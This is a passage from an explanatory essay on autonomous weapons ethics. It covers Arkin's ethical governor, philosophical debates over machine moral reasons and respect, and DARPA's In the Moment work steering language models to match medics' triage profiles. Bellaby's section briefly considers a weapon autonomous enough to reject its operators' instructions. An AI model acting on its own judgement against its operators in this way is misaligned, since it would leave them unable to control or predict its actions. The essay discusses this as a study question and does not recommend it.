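During the mission, one person can stop the robot from firing. Two people are needed to make it fire against the governor's decision, and they are first shown which rules they may be violating. The system then reports the override to military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to force the robot to fire, so that the system can err only on the side of holding fire.

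These records would help investigators establish who authorised an attack, but they would not prove that the operator understood how the rules would work in practice. The team tried out a partly built version of the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The team did not yet know whether it made people more likely to obey the law.

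### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor and adaptor in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. One scenario was loosely based on a 2006 event in which American forces decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and proposes to attack them. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

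In the simulations, the software could apply its rules correctly to the facts it received, but people had supplied all of the rules and many of the facts. They had marked the cemetery on the map, classified it as a landmark, rated the targets' importance, invented the weapon data and chosen the guilt weights. They also assumed that the robot could tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledge was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Nobody compared the system with soldiers, so the simulations provide no evidence on whether it would pass Arkin's test.

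### The governor and the man with the rifle

Suppose the armed vehicle at the edge of the contested town has a governor. Its orders allow it to attack enemy fighters, and a man has just put down his rifle to help someone who is wounded. Under Arkin's design, the vehicle would not fire, because an order that allows an attack does not require one. To see how the other checks work, suppose the commander changes the order to require the vehicle to attack any fighter it finds on the road.

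The vehicle first has to identify the man as a fighter. If its confidence is too low, it can drive closer, at some risk to itself. If its confidence is high enough, the governor checks the prohibitions. If the software does not recognise that he is surrendering or is a medic, no prohibition protects him and the obligation to attack applies.

The wounded person counts as a noncombatant if the software recognises that he is out of the fight, and a burst of gunfire at the kneeling man might hit him too. If the target's importance is 1, the governor allows no civilian harm and blocks the attack. If it is 2, the governor allows a low level of harm, and the vehicle may fire. The decision therefore depends on a rating that someone chose before the kneeling man appeared, and his giving first aid does not affect it.

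A programmer could add a prohibition on attacking anyone who is giving first aid with one line of logic. This would spare the man if the vehicle could recognise what he was doing, but somebody would have to think of this situation, and of the next one, in advance. Because the vehicle has no radio link, it also could not ask friendly forces to collect the wounded person, and if it shot a frightened householder by mistake, nobody could report the error to the adaptor.

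### Can a machine follow the law by checking rules?

Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point thinks following the law is much harder than designers assume, because people do it without noticing the abilities it requires. His *LAWS and the Law* (2024) points out that some laws are specific while others are very general. A ban on attacking near a cemetery is fairly easy to program, although someone still has to choose what distance counts as near. The duty to take "all reasonable precautions" is much harder, because almost everything it demands depends on what "reasonable" means, and communities may understand the word differently.

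A law's meaning also depends on other laws and on how people have interpreted it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit assassination, which a reader could not work out from the sentence alone. Schieman also describes rules of engagement that have let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when these seemed to be carrying the wounded to safety. The vehicles lacked the protection of a red cross or red crescent, but attacking them conflicts with the purpose of that protection. Fighters have also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons, however. The governor resolves conflicts by letting prohibitions override obligations, but a person has to decide beforehand whether a prohibition covers such vehicles.

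One could reply that a weapon only has to act as the law requires, whether or not it understands the law. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply, but he worries about machines that learn lawful behaviour from examples. Such a machine might learn a rule close to the ban on targeting civilians but with exceptions that nobody intended, and its makers could not find this out by inspecting it.

The governor partly avoids this problem because its rules are explicit. Arkin told Robohub that a logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions makes it possible to explain a system's reasoning to people, whereas deep learning does not. But the governor depends on the software that identifies targets, and a modern designer would probably use a trained neural network for that. Even with an absolute rule against attacking civilians, the network might misidentify some of them for reasons that nobody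 could discover.

Arkin (2015) answered general doubts about machine judgement before Schieman's paper appeared. In *Counterpoint*, he proposes limiting autonomous weapons to missions that need only "bounded morality", meaning moral standards for the particular situations designers planned for. His examples include guarding a demilitarised zone, countering snipers and clearing rooms. He would also restrict the weapons to intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and use them alongside soldiers. This is a good answer for a fenced border strip that civilians never enter, but it is less convincing for clearing rooms, because a room may contain a family or an armed man trying to surrender.

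To recognise a surrender, a robot has to work out what somebody intends. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello have argued that robots working among civilians would need to work out what other people are thinking. The governor has a rule for people who have surrendered, but the decisions in its simulations depended on zones, buildings and types of target, not on what anyone believed or wanted. Its programmers could easily add a statement such as "the target intends to surrender", but it would be harder for the robot to find out whether the statement was true.

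Keeping robots out of counterinsurgencies would reduce the number of these cases. Arkin also suggests that robots could take greater risks than soldiers to find out whether someone is hostile. For instance, the vehicle could approach the man with the rifle and see what he does. But it would still have to interpret his reaction. If he grabs the rifle as an armed machine drives towards him, he may be about to attack or just terrified.

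The philosopher Andreas Matthias has questioned, with good reason, whether the governor is ethical at all. Watt's device kept an engine within limits without being ethical. Arkin's governor takes its limits from the law, but that does not obviously make it ethical, since, as Schieman notes, someone can obey the law and still act immorally. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's design as an example of autonomy that falls short of moral autonomy. In Allen and Wallach's terms, the governor mostly has operational morality, because people made the moral decisions when they wrote the constraints and filled in the table. It also has a little functional morality, because it estimates the harm to people in a particular place and may hold fire as a result.

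Matthias had also argued, in an earlier paper, that operators cannot predict what a learning machine will do, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can read the governor's rules and that these rules never change during a mission. This answers the objection for the rules, but not for a neural network that identifies the targets.

Arkin and colleagues come closest to answering whether the governor is ethical when they claim that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that obeys them shows compassion too. The compassion in the law does benefit the wounded person at the roadside, but not an enemy soldier who is helping him. Arkin could reply that the label matters little, because a robot that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do would pass his test whether or not its software deserved to be called ethical. Only someone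 who thinks that a killer must be able to act for moral reasons would still object to the robot because its software isn't ethical.

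## Whether a machine can act for the right moral reasons

Some philosophers think that an agent that kills must be able to act for moral reasons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that, unlike complaints about weak sensors, better engineering could never remove. They also hoped the objection would not apply equally to driverless cars.

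One argument is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules. Another is that even a machine that always did what a good soldier would do would not act for the right reasons.

### Moral judgement and lists of rules

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), sets out the argument about rules in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
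2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Support for step 2 comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good judgement depends on general principles at all, because a fact that counts in favour of one act can count against another. For example, the pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Purves and his co-authors don't need a claim this strong. They note that even John Stuart Mill, who judged conduct by its consequences, thought nobody could write practical rules that had no exceptions.

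They leave open what moral judgement requires besides rules. It might be conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think no computer could have any of these. For this they draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that explicit instructions cannot reproduce the unspoken know-how behind human decisions.

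The argument fits programs with written rules, such as Arkin's ethical governor, but fits machine learning badly. Danaher points out that a programmer can write a procedure for finding patterns in examples and let the machine develop its own way of sorting new cases. Emulating a human brain in silicon, if anyone managed it, would also avoid the need for written rules.

How much this damages the argument depends on what "codifiable" means. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers with instructions for combining them, so it is codifiable if any finite program counts as a code. Step 1 then holds, but McDowell's and Dancy's arguments no longer support step 2, because they were writing about principles that a person could state and apply. If only principles of that kind count, their arguments do support step 2, but step 1 looks false, because a learning machine does not need anyone to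 state principles for it. Neither meaning gives both steps good support. Purves and his co-authors could reply that judgement requires consciousness and that machines will never be conscious, but the argument would then no longer be about rules.

Two of them, Jenkins and Purves, soon conceded part of the point. They wrote in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which won a television quiz, had made worries about machine "understanding" moot. Such machines can outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing. This concedes a point about performance, not judgement, and Go is a much easier case than war because its rules settle who has won. A network that learned when to hold its fire would learn from examples that people had labelled, and experienced commanders disagree about how to label the hard ones.

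Schieman has doubts about programming the laws of war, but he regards the prospects for machines as an empirical question. His view is easier to defend than the claim by Purves and his co-authors that their conclusions would hold in "every possible world where there are minds and morality".

Even a machine without moral judgement might make fewer mistakes overall than a soldier. Mistakes include misreading the facts, weighing them wrongly, and carrying out a good decision badly, for instance by firing too late. Purves and his co-authors accept that machines may become better than soldiers at reading facts and carrying out decisions. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. If these numbers were real, it would be hard to justify sending the soldier.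 Purves and his co-authors take this objection seriously and intend their argument about reasons to answer it.

### Two soldiers who obey the rules

That argument also has three steps:

1. There is a serious moral reason not to send a fighter who will kill without acting for the right moral reasons, even if he kills only those whom a good soldier would kill.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for moral reasons.
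3. Therefore, there is a serious moral reason not to deploy an autonomous weapon, however well it chooses its targets.

Two imagined cases support step 1. In the first, a racist longs to kill members of a particular ethnic group. When a country whose people mostly belong to that group invades his own, he enlists in a just war of defence. He kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, but always respects distinction and proportionality. In the second, a sociopath also fights in a just war and obeys the rules. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it.

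Purves and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about sending either man to war. The sociopath is more like an autonomous weapon, because the weapon feels no hatred. Armies do recruit some sociopaths by accident, because screening is difficult. But Purves and colleagues think a policy of deploying large numbers of sociopaths would be quite different, and they compare buying autonomous weapons to such a policy.

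They also appeal to just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how to fight. It has long required those who start a war to have a right intention, and Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to individual soldiers. International humanitarian law is less demanding. A soldier who attacks a lawful target by lawful means does not commit a war crime merely because he hates the target.

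For step 2, Purves and his co-authors rely on theories of acting for a reason. On one common view, a belief and a desire together explain the act, as when someone opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes this will let some in. On another view, the person must regard some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and his co-authors think a machine has no such beliefs, desires or attitudes. If a machine did act for reasons but could not appreciate moral ones, it would be in the sociopath's position.

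*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) offers a less demanding theory. Behaviour counts as action if it can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons the agent gave for it. Human actions have chemical and biological causes too, so a machine's circuits do not disqualify it. But the machine's reasoning would have to explain its behaviour, and a printed justification would not prove that it did, since software can compose one afterwards. The theory may also imply that agents are not responsible for what they do, if responsibility requires that they could have done otherwise. A machine that met this standard might therefore act for reasons, yet only its users could be blamed for what it did.

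### Missiles, mines and driverless cars

A guided missile does not act for moral reasons either, and few people think this alone makes it wrong to fire one. Purves and his co-authors can answer that the person who fires the missile, not the missile itself, chooses the target, and may have good reasons for that choice.

They draw the same line between an ordinary landmine, which kills anyone who steps on it, and an imaginary smart mine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their objection applies only to the smart mine, because it chooses whom to kill. They also think the smart mine would be better in another respect, because it would spare civilians. Their objection is *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it.

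*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both arguments and questions this notion of choice. It argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but could not be responsible for them. If the mine only carries out what its designers decided, we should examine their reasons, as we would for a missile. This approach works well for a mine that follows written rules, but less well for a learned system, whose designers had reasons for building it but may never have had any reason, good or bad, to kill the particular person it selects.

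Driverless cars are harder to exempt from the argument. A car whose brakes fail might have to swerve towards either a cyclist or a pedestrian, and it would have no moral reason for its choice. Purves and his co-authors say that their argument would be better if it exempted driverless cars, but that it doesn't have to. Cars are at least not built to kill, and such choices should be rare. But the main case for driverless cars is that they might save lives by misreading the road less often and reacting faster than people do, and Arkin makes much the same case for autonomous weapons.

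If the lives saved can outweigh the objection to cars, then the civilian lives saved by a sufficiently accurate weapon could outweigh the objection to weapons. Purves and his co-authors accept this and do not ask for an absolute ban. Their argument therefore keeps Arkin's comparison with soldiers but requires the weapon to outperform them by a larger margin, which they do not specify.

### When the victim's fate is the same

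An attacker's motives make no difference to the outcome for an enemy soldier killed by a missile. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that comparing reasons may even favour the machine. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but sometimes act for the wrong ones, which a weapon with no reasons cannot do, so he would prefer the weapon to ordinary troops. Only ideal soldiers, who always acted well, would have an advantage over the weapon, and the chance to save human lives by sending machines might outweigh even that advantage.

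Much of the unease about the racist soldier may also come from what he might do next. Although he obeys the rules in the story, nobody would trust him alone with prisoners. An army could sensibly reject him for this reason, but the same worry would not automatically apply to a machine that had behaved well in thorough tests. It might apply to a learned system with a flaw the tests had missed, but the objection would then be about reliability rather than moral reasons.

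The sociopath who is certain to obey the rules is a better test because this explanation is less tempting in his case. Many people would still not want him to decide who dies. They might object that he would save fewer people than someone with ordinary feelings, or that he would wrong even the people he killed lawfully.

### Compassion as a check on killing

Human Rights Watch made the practical argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Soldiers can feel for the people in front of them and hold their fire. Troops may also refuse to shoot their own people, so a dictator with robots would have less to fear from a mutiny. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and many other capacities that people need for moral decisions.

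Heller (2023), an international lawyer, replies that critics compare autonomous weapons with a mythical human who perceives accurately, reasons well and never gives way to destructive emotions. The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, which linked anger to the mistreatment of civilians, supports his view. But Human Rights Watch's argument requires only that compassion prevent more wrongful deaths than anger and fear cause, at least in some kinds of fighting. Nobody knows whether it does, partly because soldiers' decisions not to shoot rarely leave a record.

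The argument about dictators concerns whole units refusing to obey, so it doesn't depend on that balance. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Fear of heavy casualties may have influenced them as much as compassion did, but the coup's leaders still couldn't use them. Robots with humane rules would not replace this check if the ruler could change the rules.

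### Respect for an enemy

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons wrongs the people they attack, even if the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. He builds on Thomas Nagel's view that whatever one does to an enemy must be directed at him as a person. Distinguishing combatants from civilians respects the enemy as a person because the attacker has to consider whether he may attack this particular individual. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the person should live.

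Sparrow acknowledges the reply that the officer who launched the machine made the decision, just as a missile officer decides to kill people whose names she will never know. He therefore relies mainly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow takes widespread revulsion at killer robots as evidence that using one now also expresses contempt.

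In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves reply that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, then sending the machines is consistent with respect. This argument is convincing for civilians but less so for enemy soldiers, who may gain nothing from the change. Sparrow's appeal to convention also has a weakness, because his objection would fade if the public became used to these weapons, just as complaints about poor sensors fade when sensors improve.

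Jenkins and Purves later moved closer to Sparrow's position. With Skerker, they suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. On this view, an officer cannot transfer this permission to a machine, so he wrongs enemy soldiers by using one against them. This would explain why using even an accurate machine could be wrong. However, it is doubtful that soldiers have agreed to anything so specific. Conscripts never had a choice, and volunteers already accept that a mine laid weeks earlier may kill them.

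In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other. An army that ran no risk would need a different justification, closer to the one police have for using force. His argument applies equally to a pilot who flies an armed drone from another continent, so it is a reason to worry about one-sided war, but not about whether a human or a machine selects the target.

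### Whose rules should a machine follow?

Most of these critics treat the machine's lack of moral agency as a reason not to use it. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot drew a stranger conclusion about how the machine should behave.

Many people believe that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five. This prohibition applies to agents. If an avalanche changes course and buries one climber instead of five, it breaks no moral rule, and we are glad that four more people survived. Talbot and his co-authors argue that the behaviour of a robot that is not a moral agent, like that of the avalanche, cannot be wrong, so we can only ask how good its results are. They conclude that such a robot should bring about the best outcome, as consequentialism recommends, even if consequentialism is false as a theory of how people should act.

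They do not conclude that engineers may build such robots freely, because engineers and officers are agents, and it can be wrong for them to create a machine that will kill one person to save five. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct may sometimes be permitted, or even obliged, to build a robot that follows a theory she thinks is false.

If they are right, designers should not assume that a soldier's moral rules are the right rules for a machine. For weapons, though, the practical difference may be small, because the rules that bind an officer would still limit which machines he may launch. For example, he may not kill a wounded prisoner to shorten a battle, or launch a machine that he expects to do it for him.

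Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also places responsibility on people, but he thinks this counts against the weapons. He distinguishes acting autonomously, in the engineer's sense, from having autonomy in the philosopher's sense, which would let a weapon reject its instructions. He argues that a weapon that only acts autonomously remains a tool of its operators, who are responsible for what it does even if they cannot control or predict its decisions because of machine learning. A weapon that could reject its instructions would be too unreliable to use.

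One of his examples is the "signature strike", in which American forces attack people because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants, without knowing their names. If a drone learned the pattern and chose the targets, its operators would answer for deaths they neither chose nor foresaw.

Bellaby's worry about weapons that merely act autonomously is serious, though armies could reduce the risk by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. His worry about real autonomy seems overstated, because human soldiers have real autonomy too. Armies train soldiers to obey but also require them to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so they want soldiers to have some capacity to disagree. However, a machine might disagree in stranger ways, and its makers might be less able to predict when it will.

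The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes building machines that can respond to blame. A robot that has to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, so it must be able to correct itself to be useful. People often point out moral mistakes by expressing blame, so the robot should recognise blame, work out what it did wrong and change its behaviour. The article treats machine guilt as a form of error correction and argues that Purves and his co-authors rely on an outdated picture of AI.

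This is more ambitious than the guilt value in Arkin's design, which only takes weapons away. It is sound engineering advice, as long as the robot can distinguish justified criticism from an enemy's attempt to manipulate it. It is less clear whether correcting a robot in this way amounts to punishing it. Punishment usually expresses condemnation as well as changing behaviour, and a grieving family might not be satisfied with a software update.

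### Defences of the machine

Duncan MacIntosh, a Canadian philosopher, favours automating the administration and enforcement of law as far as possible. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot with sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case, we give a task to an agent we no longer directly control, and law and morality already have ways of regulating this. MacIntosh also argues that using "fire-and-forget" weapons, which act without further human control after launch, would often be morally appropriate, and he answers the objection that they violate human dignity.

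MacIntosh's comparison is helpful because armies have never had complete control over the people they send. But a lawyer can ask her client what he meant, and an officer can court-martial a soldier. MacIntosh makes an exception for cases where the limits of current robot technology may make it irresponsible to delegate a task to a machine. For an army deciding whether to send a weapon into a town, most of the difficulty is in judging whether that exception applies.

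The philosopher Don Howard also opposes a ban. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022) responds to the campaigns of Human Rights Watch and its allies. Under the standard set in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, machines must perform better than the average human soldier, but they need not be morally perfect. With Ioan Muntean, Howard has worked on neural networks that would learn moral behaviour from cases, much as people acquire virtues through practice. This approach fits McDowell's view that nobody can write virtue down as a set of rules, though it leaves open whether the network would have virtue or only good habits.

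One of Howard's examples is the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that an American gunship attacked in October 2015, killing at least 42 people. According to the American military's investigation, the crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had occupied. Before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to its headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched those of the hospital on the no-strike list. The case supports Howard's claim that machines could prevent some terrible human errors. But preventing this one would have required only a program that checked the coordinates against the list and warned the crew, not a machine with virtue or the authority to choose targets.

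*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) claims that those who want a ban must meet a substantial burden of proof, because they are asking governments to give up a potentially transformative technology, and that the moral arguments for a ban rest on dubious premises. Those premises are open to dispute, but anyone who proposes to kill people in a new way also owes them a justification. Howard's standard requires evidence about how the machines compare with soldiers, which defenders of the machines have yet to supply.

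### Back at the roadside

Suppose the man with the rifle is an ordinary enemy soldier, whom the uncrewed vehicle may lawfully kill even while he helps the wounded person.

A human soldier might spare him out of pity. If designers trained the vehicle on scenes in which experienced soldiers held their fire, it might also spare him, but without feeling anything. Purves and his co-authors would have little objection, since they are concerned with killing. They mention a "merit gap", where there may be nobody to praise when a machine does something admirable, but they consider this much less serious than having nobody to blame.

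If the vehicle fires, they would say something is wrong even though the attack is lawful, because the vehicle could not appreciate any reason for or against killing him. Sparrow would add that it treated him with contempt. An artillery crew shelling the same road would not have considered him individually either, but they could not have seen him kneel. The vehicle recorded him kneeling and was unable to care about it.

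Human Rights Watch would prefer a soldier who might be moved by the sight. Heller could answer that a soldier who had lost a friend that morning might shoot sooner than the vehicle would. Howard would compare the vehicle's record with that of average soldiers over many such encounters, and MacIntosh would ask whether it was responsible to delegate this task to this machine. Nobody can yet compare such vehicles with soldiers, because there is no record of how the vehicles behave around people who stop fighting to help the wounded.

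On the view Talbot defends with Jenkins and Purves, the vehicle should do whatever leads to the best outcome. That might mean sparing both people, or killing both if the man was likely to return to the fight and kill several others. The wounded person is not a lawful target, so an officer who knew the vehicle might reason this way should not launch it.

Bellaby would hold the officer responsible for the shot, even though the officer had no radio link and could not have stopped it. The officer had to use his own moral judgement earlier, when he decided whether to send the vehicle to a road where it was likely to meet civilians and wounded people.

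## Copying trusted human decision-makers: DARPA's In the Moment programme

An officer deciding whether to let a machine act alone needs a reason to trust it. Engineers usually provide one by testing the machine on problems with known answers and counting its mistakes, but they cannot do this for decisions on which people with good judgement disagree. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set up the In the Moment programme to find another basis for trust. The programme started with battlefield medicine rather than weapons.

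DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, concentrates on triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. Two experienced surgeons may choose differently between the same two patients without either being clearly wrong. The programme's premise is that people will delegate such decisions more readily to an algorithm that decides as someone they trust would. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts this approach with the usual practice of judging a system by its error rate. His programme instead examines human traits, such as tolerance for risk or a habit of following rules, that engineers could build into an algorithm.

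DARPA imagined that a small unit without a doctor might carry an algorithm modelled on a group of expert medics, or that the surgeon commanding a field hospital might tune one to decide as she would, since she would probably have to answer for its decisions. In both cases the algorithm would act without human approval, and DARPA excluded bids that relied on such approval. It also wanted users to be able to retune the algorithms, because a commander's intentions and the rules of engagement change from one situation to the next.

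### Turning a medic's choices into a profile

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how a person decides, which engineers can tune an algorithm to match. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four that the programme tested:

- *Merit focus*: how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
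- *Affiliation focus*: how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- *Personal safety*: how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- *Search or stay*: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Researchers infer these tendencies from a medic's answers to questions, called probes, asked during a scenario. Most probes offer a few fixed options that express an attribute to different degrees. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) used probes and psychological questionnaires to study an attribute called volume of life, the tendency to save as many people as possible. A medic who scores high on it might treat several moderately injured patients before one who is close to death.

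Cohn's team, most of whom work for the contractor Soar Technology, found that a single number was a poor description of a medic. Someone who usually tries to save the most people does not do so every time. The team therefore turned each medic's answers into a curve by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each answer and adds the bumps together:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

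Here the xᵢ are the scores of the medic's *n* answers, K is the shape of the bump and *h* is its width. The peak of the curve shows what the medic usually does, and its spread shows how much she varies. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes for each medic in each scenario, but they used far fewer. Smoothing a dozen answers produces a neat curve, but it doesn't show how the medic would have answered the probes she wasn't given.

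### Steering an algorithm

The programme's teams mostly steered large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company Kitware, gave a model written instructions explaining what an attribute meant and whether to show a high or low level of it. To match a high level, they ran the model five times with the "high" instruction and five times with the "low" one. A choice gained a vote each time the model made it under the "high" instruction and lost a vote each time the model made it under the "low" one.

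They tested this on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Without steering, a version of Meta's Llama 2 chose the option matching a target about half the time. With instructions and voting, it matched high targets 83 percent of the time and low targets 86 percent. Falcon, another model, improved little or not at all. Researchers had written the scenarios so that the right label for each option would be obvious to a person, so the result shows that a model can follow the definition of an attribute, which is easier than copying a particular medic.

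Kitware later gave the language model a smaller role. In the newer method, the model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target profile. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this method, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets it out for researchers.

In one of Hu's scenarios, two profiles can lead to different decisions. A rural ambulance crew has loaded a wounded man when it learns that a shop clerk in equally serious condition is lying inside the shop. The police say that the man in the ambulance is an armed robber who shot the clerk. The ambulance can take only one patient.

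Suppose that medic A cares a lot about continuing to treat a patient once she has started (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less about merit (0.4). Medic B has the opposite priorities (0.4 and 0.9). The ratings below are invented, and the distances are straight-line.

| Option | Continuing care | Merit | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the robber | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
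| Unload him and take the clerk | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

An algorithm aligned with A chooses the robber and one aligned with B chooses the clerk, and both are correct by the programme's standard because each matches its medic. When Hu and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards continuing care, it also kept treating the robber, and its output included the statement that judging a patient's worthiness would be inappropriate.

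Kitware claims that having the model rate options, rather than choose between them, reduces unintended bias. This makes it easier to inspect how the options are weighed, but a biased model could still give biased ratings, and the choice would be calculated from them.

### The alignment score

To compare an algorithm with a medic, Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P describes the medic's choices, Q describes the algorithm's and M is the average of the two, then:

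JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so a low divergence means high alignment. Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves more people in 80 percent of probes. An algorithm that does so in 70 percent has a divergence of about 0.01 from her, while one that does so in 20 percent has a divergence of about 0.28.

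This measure compares overall patterns of choices without matching them case by case. An algorithm could, like the medic, save more people in exactly 80 percent of the probes and get a perfect score, yet disagree with her in up to 40 percent of them, because its exceptions could be different probes from hers. DARPA wanted algorithms to show the same attributes as the trusted humans in the same contexts, which the divergence alone does not measure.

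### Do people delegate more readily?

DARPA proposed a blind test in which triage professionals would see decisions by an aligned algorithm, an unsteered baseline and a human expert, then choose which to trust with future decisions. The agency wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60 percent of the time in the first phase and 85 percent in the second.

The first structured experiment by Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. The team thought it had used too few probes and had left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities, so it added estimates of how badly each patient was hurt. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but results were weak for quality of life, the tendency to favour patients likely to recover well. The team then rescored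 this study using the answers of a larger comparison group and found a link for both attributes. The new scoring may be better, but changing the scoring after a disappointing result gives researchers another chance to find a link by luck, so the new method needs testing on new participants.

McVay and colleagues, who include the programme's evaluation team, have stronger evidence. They recruited 75 American military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed participants decisions made by aligned, misaligned and baseline AIs. Trust rose with alignment; the correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 percent of forced choices, and each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned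 AI by 2.75.

The 85 percent figure looks like a much stronger effect than the correlations, which mean that alignment accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Both results can be true because a slight preference is enough to settle a choice between two options. But medics who had to choose between two decision-makers could not answer that they would rather decide for themselves. The result therefore shows which algorithm medics would prefer, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would hand over a patient to either.

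DARPA did not let one company both build and evaluate the algorithms. But two Kitware researchers co-authored the paper reporting these results, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the builders. Kitware, a contractor describing its own work, says its AI outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings.

A separate pilot suggests that people without medical expertise may react similarly. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no triage training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the artificial decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. However, the survey covered both how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how closely it matched the participant's approach, so some of this link may come from the questions themselves.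 The paper also claims that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but that combined effect was not statistically significant.

### The British trials and the move to cybersecurity

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated mass casualty events. They then showed each participant decisions that appeared to come from a lead medic but were made by an AI, which was either aligned or misaligned with that participant. Participants decided whether they trusted the "medic" enough to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

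Dstl's account, published on 26 March 2026, says that the findings will inform further research. It gives no sample size or results, so it provides no evidence yet that the American results hold in Britain.

Hiding the AI's identity is a sensible way to isolate the effect of alignment, because participants cannot react to the idea of a machine. But a medic in a real war would know that the decision-maker was an AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which people delegated more readily to an AI than to a person. Attachment to a robot might also change people's trust. Researchers would need to repeat the test with participants who know they are judging an AI to find out how much of the effect of alignment remains.

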